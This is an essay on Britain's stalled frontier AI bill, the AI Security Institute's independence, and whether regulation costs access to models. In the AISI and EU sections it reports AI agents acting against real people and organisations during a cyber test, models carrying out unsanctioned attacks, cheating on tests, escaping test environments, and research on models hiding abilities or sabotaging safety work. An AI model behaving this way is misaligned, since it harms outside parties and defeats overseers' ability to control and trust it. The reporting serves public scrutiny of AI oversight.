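Breese reports that in autumn 2026 Narayan told an audience at the Labour conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses human control. Narayan said that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model there. He concluded that a bill would add little.

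John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train a model on its own material or on material it has licensed. A developer that copies material without permission risks a civil claim from the owners but is unlikely to have committed a crime. The practical difficulty is the cost of licensing very large datasets.

Breese also describes the case in which British courts came closest to the question. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, alleging among other things that it had copied Getty's photographs to train its image generator. Getty dropped that claim after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain. A company can thus avoid British copyright law by training a model abroad, and then offer it to British users.

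That is a problem for Narayan's argument as well as for Getty. Labour promised to regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models, and nearly all of them train those models in other countries. Even if Britain banned building such models on its territory, the ban would not cover one built in California and sold in Britain. Narayan's public remark is reliable evidence that the minister responsible did not want a bill in autumn 2026, but it is poor evidence for why none had appeared by then, since ministers could have made the same argument in 2024 and instead promised a law.

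### Changes of minister and department

Official records document the turnover from Kendall's arrival in September 2025 to Burnham's closure of the department in July 2026. Each newcomer had to learn the subject and decide whether to adopt a predecessor's plan. The last change was the most disruptive because it broke up the team that would have held any draft.

None of this can explain the missed Christmas date or the decision to wait for a larger bill, because Kyle held the post throughout both, but it is a reasonable explanation for what happened to the work on compulsory tests. Burnham had not shown much interest in the subject beforehand. According to Khan, he had said he needed persuading to have a cabinet minister for AI at all. Barker remarks that Burnham's first four months in office suggest his timetable for new safeguards could shift dramatically, so the government's position in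 any given month may not be settled.

But turnover alone does not stop a bill. The cyber bill began in the same department, went through the same changes, and had nearly passed Parliament by December 2026. It had a published text, a place in the timetable and regulators waiting for it. The frontier bill had no published text, so an incoming minister could drop it without having to withdraw anything.

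### Rules that go out of date

A government spokesperson told the Guardian in February 2025 that ministers would consult the public to ensure their approach could keep up with a fast-moving technology. A year earlier, under the Conservatives, Donelan had given a similar reason for waiting. The worry is reasonable, because AISI has found that models' cyber abilities are growing quickly. If the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every six months, it grows sixteenfold in two years, and a legal threshold set by that measure at Christmas 2024 would have been badly out of date by Christmas 2026. The business committee, which wants legislation, agrees that regulation will have to become more flexible to keep pace. AISI's warning about current safety methods also makes legislating harder, because a law that required developers to use a particular method might lock in one that fails.

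The short bill of 2024 would have avoided most of this. It would have required companies to hand over their models, and AISI could have changed its tests without returning to Parliament. Rapid progress makes such a duty more useful, because old test results go out of date sooner. The government's own cyber clause follows the same approach. The Act grants a broad power, and ministers set the details in regulations they can replace.

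Ministers before and after the 2024 election have publicly given the speed of change in AI as a reason for the delay, and there is little doubt that they believed it to some extent. It is a good reason to draft a law carefully, and perhaps to leave numbers out of it, but a weak reason to have no law. It also doesn't explain the timing, since it was already widely known that AI was changing quickly when Labour wrote its manifesto.

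### Whether the record shows capture

Labour promised binding law and then moved away from it, which meets the first part of Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof better than it meets the other parts. Ministers may reply that they learned more about the costs, but they have not published an assessment that would let anyone check.

It is harder to show that policy moved towards what the industry wanted. Developers avoided a duty, which most companies would welcome, but Burnham has said that some people at the leading laboratories thought intervention was needed. To show that the outcome suited the companies, a critic would have to know what each told the government about the short bill in late 2024, when ministers were deciding whether to publish it.

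The evidence is weakest on why the bill was delayed. The Guardian's sources said ministers worried about how AI companies and the Trump administration might react, but did not say that any company had asked for the delay. Lindblom would still count ministers' worry about companies as business power, but under Wei and colleagues' definition of capture, a politician's guess about how an industry will react is at best a borderline case of industry influence.

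Delay is also common in British lawmaking. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, notes that the cyber bill has been in development for more than five years and that ministers have repeatedly put it off. A Lords committee complained in November that the government's legislative programme was not keeping pace with threats to the country. Governments that have not been captured often legislate late too, so two missed dates are weak evidence of capture. The frontier bill differs in that ministers never published a draft, although one Labour source said a version existed in 2024.

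The most useful evidence would be that draft, if it exists, the advice officials gave Kyle between the American election and the Guardian's report, and records of his meetings with developers in the same months. If officials warned mainly of tariffs or a breach with Washington, the case for capture by AI companies would be much weaker. If a provision disappeared from the draft soon after a company objected to it, critics would have the causal link they now lack.

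## Whether the AI Security Institute kept its independence

Because Britain has no frontier AI law, AISI's tests are the main official check on the most powerful models. AISI cannot order a company to do anything, so its value depends on what it chooses to examine and what it is willing to publish. Critics suspected that both had changed when the government announced the institute's new name and its partnership with Anthropic in the same press release on 14 February 2025.

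AI companies were involved from the beginning. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that the pace of development had surprised even them. The people whose models the institute would test had helped convince him that the subject was urgent. Because contact with the companies began before 2025, it cannot by itself explain a change of direction that year.

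### The new name

Kyle announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and the institute would assess frontier models with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

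Kyle also claimed that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. But ruling out work on bias would be a change if the institute had ever done any. In a Fortune report, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) pointed out that Sunak had asked the institute to look at social harms too. It had considered whether AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services, and had invited grant applications on both.

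Ten days after the speech, Kyle (2025) explained the division of labour in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee. His department would deal with bias through a competition for technical remedies to discrimination and its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that a system does what its supplier claims. Responsibility for bias therefore stayed within the government but moved from a team of testers to a ministry that was also promoting AI, and which closed seventeen months later.

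Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Meyer that the move appeared to signal that bias was no longer a priority for the government, and that nobody knew who would now deal with it. Meyer thought the institute had also stopped working on the risk of humans losing control of AI, and that Britain was aligning itself with Trump. The Stack's *UK.gov takes a sharp right on AI governance* took a similar view of the politics and added that the move also aligned Britain with Anthropic. Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, worried more about the work with the Ministry of Defence. She feared that superficial checks would clear AI systems for military use before they were ready, and argued that evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships".

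The best evidence that the partnership influenced the remit is that both were announced on the same day, but this is weak. Any developer would benefit if the state stopped testing for bias, so dropping the subject did not favour Anthropic in particular. American politics explains the choice better. Meyer described the Trump administration as hostile to diversity programmes, and three days before the renaming Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration. No published document shows that either Anthropic or Washington asked for the change.

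### The work before and after

Readers can check Kyle's claim against AISI's blog, where the institute announces its research, agreements and test results. The table categorizes posts from February 2024 to late October 2026 based on their titles and summaries. Some posts could go in more than one row, or in none, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Subject | Before the renaming (12 months) | After (20 months) |
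|---|---|---|
| All posts | 25 | 72 |
| AI evading human control or oversight | 2 | 19 |
| AI's influence on people's beliefs and behaviour | 1 | 4 |
| Crime, apart from cyber-attacks | 0 | 3 |
| Bias or freedom of speech | 0 | 0 |

Meyer was wrong about loss of control. In August 2024 the institute planned a series of studies on it using safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Work of this kind grew after the renaming. Less than a month after Kyle's speech, AISI set out its approach to both misuse and loss of control. That spring it released a test of whether models can copy themselves without help, and in May 2025 it published a research agenda. Later studies covered models that hide their abilities, models that might sabotage safety research, and ways to monitor AI agents that may be untrustworthy.

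The growth partly reflects a bigger staff and more capable models. But it also fits what Kyle told Onwurah in February 2025, when he cited the *International AI Safety Report*'s warning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. That October, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, speaking for the government in the Lords, listed autonomous systems among the institute's subjects, alongside cyber-attacks, chemical and biological risks, and crime.

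AISI also kept studying some of AI's social effects. In 2025 it published research on whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, and a study in the journal *Science* on how AI persuades people. In 2026 it studied chatbots that flatter their users and whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. In April 2025 it awarded 20 grants for research on making society more resilient to AI, through a competition it had opened under its old name.

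The institute published no posts on bias in either period. The renaming therefore dropped a subject on which it had hardly published, though it might have done so later. Kyle was broadly right about the work AISI was doing, though, as Birtwistle said, it would no longer do work the previous government had asked for. That omission may matter more than it did in 2025 as AI spreads through public services.

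AISI gave its most prominent warning about loss of control in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which its two directors published on the institute's website on 30 November. As The Straits Times reported, they wrote that AI able to improve itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also believed, while stressing their uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to control it. The letter shows that the institute had not dropped the subject, but it is weaker evidence of independence from companies, because some company leaders were giving similar warnings. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Amodei had called on governments in September to "pace the frontier".

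### Unwelcome results

A better sign of independence is a published result that a partner would rather have kept quiet. The clearest example concerns Anthropic, the first company to sign a memorandum. In its *Incident Report* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test. It counted 19 such actions and attributed 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to an OpenAI model. AISI detected the activity on 28 July and published its account in August, so neither company can have delayed it for long.

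In the report, AISI also admitted that it had misconfigured some of the tasks, had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, and had been too slow to reconsider whether increasingly capable models should have open internet access. It said it intended to have METR, an independent evaluation group, review the incident. In October AISI published a further study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

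On 28 September, AISI published findings that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than its predecessors. Four days earlier, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Politico had reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI thus criticised an important partner's model while its access to future models was in doubt.

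Some commentators wondered whether the incidents that AISI disclosed in August were a stunt to show off how powerful the developers' tools were, according to Out-Law. A report of alarming ability can work as an advertisement, but AISI had to admit its own mistakes to make the disclosure, which makes a stunt unlikely. Companies would also gain little from AISI's finding that frontier models cheat in tests, or from its work on breaking the safeguards of the best-defended systems. Customers want reliable products, so news that a model misbehaves more often than the previous version is poor advertising.

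AISI's posts still leave out some information about its testing. In late 2024 it twice published what it called a pre-deployment evaluation, first of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then of OpenAI's o1, both jointly with its American counterpart. It has not used that description in a title since. Its later posts about particular companies' models have mostly dealt with cyber abilities and misbehaviour. None has included results on how far a named commercial model could help someone make a biological weapon, though AISI may be right to keep those results secret. AISI has not named a Google model in any title or summary either, although it tests them and compares several models at once in its broader studies.

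The published cases show that AISI can report unwelcome findings about its partners, but not that it always does. To check whether it does, outsiders would need a list of the models it has tested, with the reason for withholding each unpublished result. Even without the results, they could see from the list whether AISI publishes less about some companies than others.

### The terms of access

Companies give AISI more access than they give ordinary customers. In the incident report, the institute describes itself as a "trusted testing partner" that can switch off the filters developers use to block dangerous requests. AISI needs this access because a test with the filters on measures the filters as well as the model. It therefore depends on each developer for both the model and the test conditions.

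The detailed terms are not public. Outsiders don't know how long before release a company must hand over a model, whether AISI is entitled to the final version, or what happens if the two sides disagree. Nor do they know whether companies may read a draft, ask for cuts or prevent publication.

Letting developers read drafts would not necessarily compromise the institute. They can correct factual errors and point out trade secrets, and security researchers commonly tell a company about a flaw privately so that it can fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. A right to veto publication would be much more serious. The August report suggests that either the two companies have no veto or neither chose to use it, but one publication isn't enough to tell which.

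Companies may not need a formal veto, because AISI needs access to their next models and knows they can refuse. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A tester in that position could soften its wording without being asked, and no published contract would reveal it. This is a reason to want powers to compel access. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed giving such powers to a dedicated regulator. It praised AISI's technical ability but described the body as disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

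### Company money

Companies also help to fund AISI's Alignment Project, which pays for outside research on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project began in July 2025 with more than £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined, and the total reached £27 million.

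OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund and nearly half of the money added in February. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives that figure but no amounts for Microsoft, Anthropic or Amazon. AI companies therefore provided at least a fifth of the fund, but their full share is unknown. Amazon also supplies computing to grant-holders, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, but the value of that computing is undisclosed.

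| Company | Agreement with the government or AISI | Money for the Alignment Project | Unfavourable result in a post about a named model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Memorandum, February 2025 | Amount undisclosed | Mythos 5, August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Memorandum, July 2025 | £5.6 million | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Two memoranda, December 2025 | Not a listed funder | None |
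| Microsoft | Research partnership with AISI, May 2026 | Amount undisclosed | None |

The only two companies that signed a memorandum and also gave money are the only two whose models AISI has criticised by name. One would expect the opposite if donations led to gentler treatment. But these companies also make several of the strongest models, so AISI has more reason to write about them.

OpenAI's single contribution to the grant programme does not pay the testers' salaries, and it is worth about a tenth of AISI's annual budget. The Associated Press reported that the American centre's $10 million a year was about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, which implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI. Losing OpenAI's money would hurt the grant programme but would not threaten the institute.

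Company money is more likely to influence which subjects researchers study. Alignment research helps a developer make a product that behaves as intended, so companies have a commercial reason to support it. They have less reason to pay for studies of bias in hiring software or of job losses. AISI shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed them before it funded 60. This gives some protection against a project winning because a sponsor favours it. But AISI's *The Alignment Project* says that the funders may consider projects above the usual £1 million limit, and it doesn't explain how much say each funder would have.

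Seven outside advisers guide the project's direction, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s page about its backers. One is a researcher at Google DeepMind. Another is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants. The advisers may have had no part in choosing the winners, but AISI doesn't explain in its account of the selection how it handled the overlap. Such overlap would arise in any small field where the leading experts also run the leading projects, and the usual remedy is to publish who took part in each decision.

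AISI promised a second round of grants for summer 2026. Without giving a reason, it has since closed applications and said it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### Staff and their next jobs

AISI's technical team grew from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than 100, including people the institute calls senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute also opened an office in San Francisco, close to the developers. The government has not published how many staff came from companies AISI tests, how many have left for them, or how many own shares in them. New recruits had to declare their interests under the process that Donelan described to peers in 2024, but the results of that process are not public.

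People who join AISI from an AI company may be tougher on that company because they know where to look, but those who hope to join one have more reason to be careful about offending it. AISI pays less than the private sector, so a tester who moves to a developer can expect a large pay rise.

The best-documented possible conflict of interest is outside AISI. In September 2026 Onwurah wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford, the prime minister's former AI adviser, in a letter the House of Commons published. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made before allowing it. ARIA and Anthropic both fund the Alignment Project, so Clifford worked for one of its funders while chairing another. No evidence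 has emerged that he influenced a grant or a test.

Jade Leung's two jobs raise a different worry. Until the end of September 2026 she was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, a role that included economic growth. According to the Cabinet Office, Narayan credited her with building the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones. She was therefore helping to attract data centres while leading the technical work of the body that tests models from the companies that use them. Leung has not been accused of softening a result. But if an AISI finding had threatened an investment, she would have had to advise the prime minister on both the finding and the investment.

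### The American comparison

The United States shows how a testing body can lose its independence to politicians even when companies want to strengthen it. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, AISI's partner in the 2024 tests, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, a few months after the British institute changed its name. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

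Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre to report to it informally. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the agency's story on ABC News, also reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research. In April its new director lost the job within days of starting. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters of the change think closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

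The claim about reporting to the White House rests on anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The halt in publication is better established, because members of Congress had been asking about it since August. The halt also seems to predate the new reporting arrangement, which the sources called recent, so the arrangement probably didn't cause it. AISI and the centre last published a joint result in July, on the Chinese model Kimi K3.

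Companies do not appear to have caused the centre's decline, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give it more money and support. The company had reason to ask, since a respected public tester can reassure customers and may discourage stricter laws. Developers can therefore want a capable tester even when a government would prefer that it kept quiet.

Britain's institute is open to the same pressure. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that it has been part of the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, since July 2026. Ministers could already steer it directly. Kyle wrote to Onwurah that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country. The arm's-length status he promised in 2024 depended on the frontier bill and disappeared with it. No law requires AISI to publish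 anything, so a minister could stop its reports without asking Parliament.

So far ministers have let AISI keep publishing. It released about a dozen posts between the July reorganisation and the end of October, including its account of its own failure. It has been less open with MPs. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that its request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, though the upheaval in government that summer may explain the delay.

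The letter from de Zoete and Burnikell was a weak test of AISI's independence from ministers, because Burnham quoted it to support the international agreement he wanted. A harder test would be a critical report on a government service that runs on a partner's model, such as the GOV.UK assistant that Anthropic was chosen to help build. Such a report would embarrass both the company and the ministers who picked it. None of AISI's posts has yet covered such a service.

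## Whether regulating would cost a government its access to models

AISI needs permission from American companies, and lately from the American government, to test a model before its release. British officials worry that a binding law would put this permission at risk, and Reynolds warned in December 2026 that Britain could also lose access to the finished models. Britain briefly lost both kinds of access in 2026, although it had passed no frontier AI law.

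### The promise made at Bletchley Park

The voluntary arrangement dates from the AI safety summit that Rishi Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Greg Clark, who then chaired the Commons science committee, described the result as an agreement that developers would submit new models to the institute. But before the July 2024 general election, his committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused and to publish its reasons.

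The committee could suggest only publicity as a penalty, because the companies had broken no law. Shaming a company is also awkward for a government that may soon need access to that company's next model.

Access did improve. AISI tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release in late 2024, and by 2026 it could examine models that almost nobody else had access to. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) describes the results AISI reported in May 2026 for a newer version of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic considered too powerful for general release. The system card OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 lists AISI's evaluations of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it.

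Meanwhile, the US government was taking closer control of who could access new models. On 2 June the Trump administration set up a voluntary check on the most capable models before release. OpenAI then offered GPT-5.6 for weeks only to a short list of organisations whose names it had shared with the government, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. No American laboratory had previously limited a frontier model to a government-approved list.

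### Six weeks in autumn 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI, although American testing organisations did receive it. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. AISI had not lost access to new models altogether, since it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that same week, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

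The Cabinet Office responded that AISI continued to collaborate closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic. However, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites Financial Times sources who said the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at AISI.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American policy on cyber security, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A senior official told Politico that the request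 was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

Two days before the Politico story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI would not get to test them first, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). In about three weeks, the institute had apparently missed early access to four models.

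It is unclear who decided to keep Mythos 5.1 from AISI. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit it. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that Anthropic restricted access because the White House had ordered American companies to stop sharing. But Politico had described a request, not an order, and the model launched more than three weeks before Politico's report. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the American government to offer the model to more partners at home and abroad. The policy for every new model that the official described would explain the decision, but AISI tested Astra in the same week. Either American testers had already finished with Astra or officials were applying the policy unevenly.

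The White House gave way on 11 October, according to the Telegraph, which credited lobbying by Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), relaying a Reuters story, reported that American developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the administration. On 12 October, Narayan confirmed that AISI would keep its access. He said that Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure it, and gave some of the credit to the meeting of ministers and technology executives that King Charles had hosted.

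Narayan told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models. When pressed on whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). His caution was sensible, since the White House could make the same request again when the next model is ready.

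### Who can switch access off

Both the companies and the American government can stop AISI's early tests, and each appears to have done so without being prompted by a British law. In 2024, some developers did not hand over models while British ministers were still relying on voluntary promises. In 2026, the White House wanted American officials to test models first, for US security reasons.

The White House's request could work without legal force because, after the export directive of June, both companies knew that the administration could turn a request into an order. Anthropic had a further reason to be careful. According to the newsletter AI Central, the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk in March because it refused to loosen its safeguards for military use. Anthropic was therefore unlikely to defy Washington to please a British tester.

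British ministers could rely only on persuasion. It worked in October, and AISI's reputation probably helped, but it took about six weeks from the launch of Mythos 5.1. That is a long time when companies release several models a month.

A statutory power would have helped with some of these models but not others. If Parliament had made testing by AISI a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain, Anthropic would have had to wait for AISI before offering Opus 5.5, which it was selling to the public, to British customers. The condition would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. It also could not have overruled the White House. If Britain demanded a model and the White House forbade an American company to share it, the company would most likely obey the White House and delay the British launch. The law would then have protected the public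 from an untested model, but British customers would have had to wait longer for it.

### Early access for testers and access for everyone else

Four Anthropic models from 2026 show how the two kinds of access can come apart.

| Model | Early access for AISI | Access for British users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring | Yes | Only for selected partners |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Yes, but with little time to test | Withdrawn within days, later restored |
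| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | No | None at launch |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Reportedly not | Yes |

Anthropic, not a regulator, kept Mythos Preview from the public. It wrote in its system card that it had decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities, and it gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive work on cyber security. The government learned of a danger from AISI's tests, but the tests did not give British companies access to the model. British customers could buy Opus 5.5, although the state's testers had apparently not seen it first.

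Developers have a stronger commercial incentive to keep selling their models in Britain than to keep sharing unreleased ones with AISI. A developer that leaves the British market loses its revenue there to rivals that stay, whereas one that stops sharing unreleased models with AISI loses useful advice and some credibility, but no sales. AISI's access is therefore likely to be the more fragile of the two, and the events of September fit this. Ministers' warnings that Britain could lose "access" because of a law are more plausible if they mean AISI's access than if they mean everyone's.

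### How often models arrive late

The most systematic evidence on public availability is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published in June 2026. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares each model's release in the EU and Britain with its release in the United States, and gives the most likely reason for any delay, judged from public sources.

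| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, compared with the United States | 11% | 7% |
| The same figure for Meta alone | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model | 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |
| Publicly released models delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

The percentages come to roughly 41 releases in the EU and 26 in Britain. GovAI counted 68 cases, so a model that was late in both places probably counts twice. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of them to regulation. In nine others the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

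Smith cites the 7% as evidence that regulation is already delaying British access to frontier models. Some models did arrive late, usually because of regulation, but the law responsible was mostly data protection law, especially its restrictions on training with people's personal data. Image, audio and live video features met more obstacles than text. Britain had these rules before it had any plan to regulate frontier AI. In January 2025, when Britain had no AI law, OpenAI's video generator Sora was unavailable there as well as in the EU (Fortune, 2025).

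The 7% also overstates what Britain lost. GovAI counted minor releases the same as major ones, and Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall ability. Meta's high rate raises the average, so the other three companies together delayed or withheld less than 7% of their releases in Britain. Delays also became rarer over time. GovAI suggests this was because the companies had become more commercial and better at complying with the law, or because regulators had made the rules clearer.

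Research based on public sources may overstate the effect of regulation, because it relies partly on what companies choose to say, and a company with an unfinished product may find it convenient to blame a regulator. A count of releases may also understate the effect, because it leaves out any model that a company never released anywhere because it expected trouble with regulators, and it does not show how much a late release hurt the firms waiting for it.

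GovAI measured the share of individual releases that came late or never came, which is a milder problem than the total loss of access that Reynolds fears. A government could use its findings to estimate the cost of some delay, which in the worked example was much smaller than the cost of withdrawal. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, did not argue against having rules, but told Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, that policymakers should take delays into account when they design and apply rules for AI.

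Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, yet more models were released late in the EU than in Britain. GovAI attributes this to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to regulators there taking longer to explain how the law applied to language models. If unclear duties slow releases down, the cyber bill, which leaves the details to later regulations, could delay more of them than a stricter but more precise law.

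TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe in 2025, and brought its chatbots for WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram to the EU 18 months after the United States. The consumer federation BEUC and the privacy group noyb replied that developers should make products that respect their customers' safety and privacy. On their view, some of the delays in GovAI's data show the law working as intended.

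### The EU since August 2026

The EU has gone further than Britain by passing a binding law on general-purpose AI models, the AI Act. Developers of the largest models must test them for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

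If binding duties drove companies away, the first signs might have appeared before enforcement began. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed or prevented any release in the Act's first ten months. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported the same result. By August 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*. Meta, the company that had most often kept models out of Europe, declined to sign. This suggests that withdrawal depends on a company's strategy as well as on the law.

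The harder test of whether regulating AI companies jeopardises access to their models began in August 2026. The European Commission soon turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Euronews reported in October that the Commission had asked the companies how they contain and test their models, and Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations, perhaps that month. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such tests because the EU AI Act exempts research.

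So far the companies have argued about the law and complied with it patchily, and there have been no reports of either company pulling its models out of the EU. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by AIAL, an AI accountability laboratory in Dublin, examined one of the Act's simpler duties, publishing a summary of the material used to train a model. It found 39 summaries, with 20 still missing. Many of the 39 were hard to find, and OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act. A developer that dislikes a British law seems likelier to stay in the market and do the minimum than to leave.

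Leaving might not release a company from the Act. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public. If courts agree, a developer would gain less by withholding a model from European customers, although the Commission would struggle to enforce the rule against a company with no business in Europe.

Britain cannot assume that it would fare as well. The EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 70 million, so a developer has much more to lose by leaving the EU. A British law that largely copied the EU's duties would cost developers little extra, since they already have to meet them. If a law required something new, such as handing every frontier model to AISI before release, developers' only reason to comply would be the value of the British market. Four months is also too short to see the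 effect of a fine, and the Commission has not yet fined a frontier developer under the Act.

### California and New York

California passed SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, so they could not avoid the law as easily as they could avoid a foreign one.

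Companies kept releasing models while California's SB 53 was in force, including GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. However, the law lets developers write their own safety policies, which most of the large ones already had, and it gives the state no power to test a model before release or block its release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American research institute CSIS, compares state bills with the EU's AI Act and the companies' voluntary policies, and finds an imperfect consensus among them. When a law requires roughly what companies already do, their acceptance of it is weak evidence of how they would react to compulsory tests.

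New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties on large developers. It was not due to take effect until January 2027, so it offers no evidence yet on whether companies would withdraw.

Federal action is more informative because it has been more intrusive. Developers have accepted an export directive that took models off the market and a government list of permitted users for GPT-5.6. They stayed because they had no other home country, so Britain could not count on them to accept as much. But their conduct undermines the idea that developers will abandon a market as soon as a state demands to examine a model before release.

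### Would a law end AISI's early access?

The evidence about public availability is fairly reassuring, but it doesn't show whether companies would go on helping AISI.

Comparing Britain with the EU can't settle whether regulating would cost a government its access to models. In July 2026, Narayan told MPs that only Britain, outside the United States, had pre-release access. The EU had a binding law at the time and Britain did not. But the Commission could not yet enforce its law, and AISI had been building relationships and expertise since 2023. Companies may have favoured Britain because it had better testers, and two cases are too few to tell whether they also favoured it because it had no binding law.

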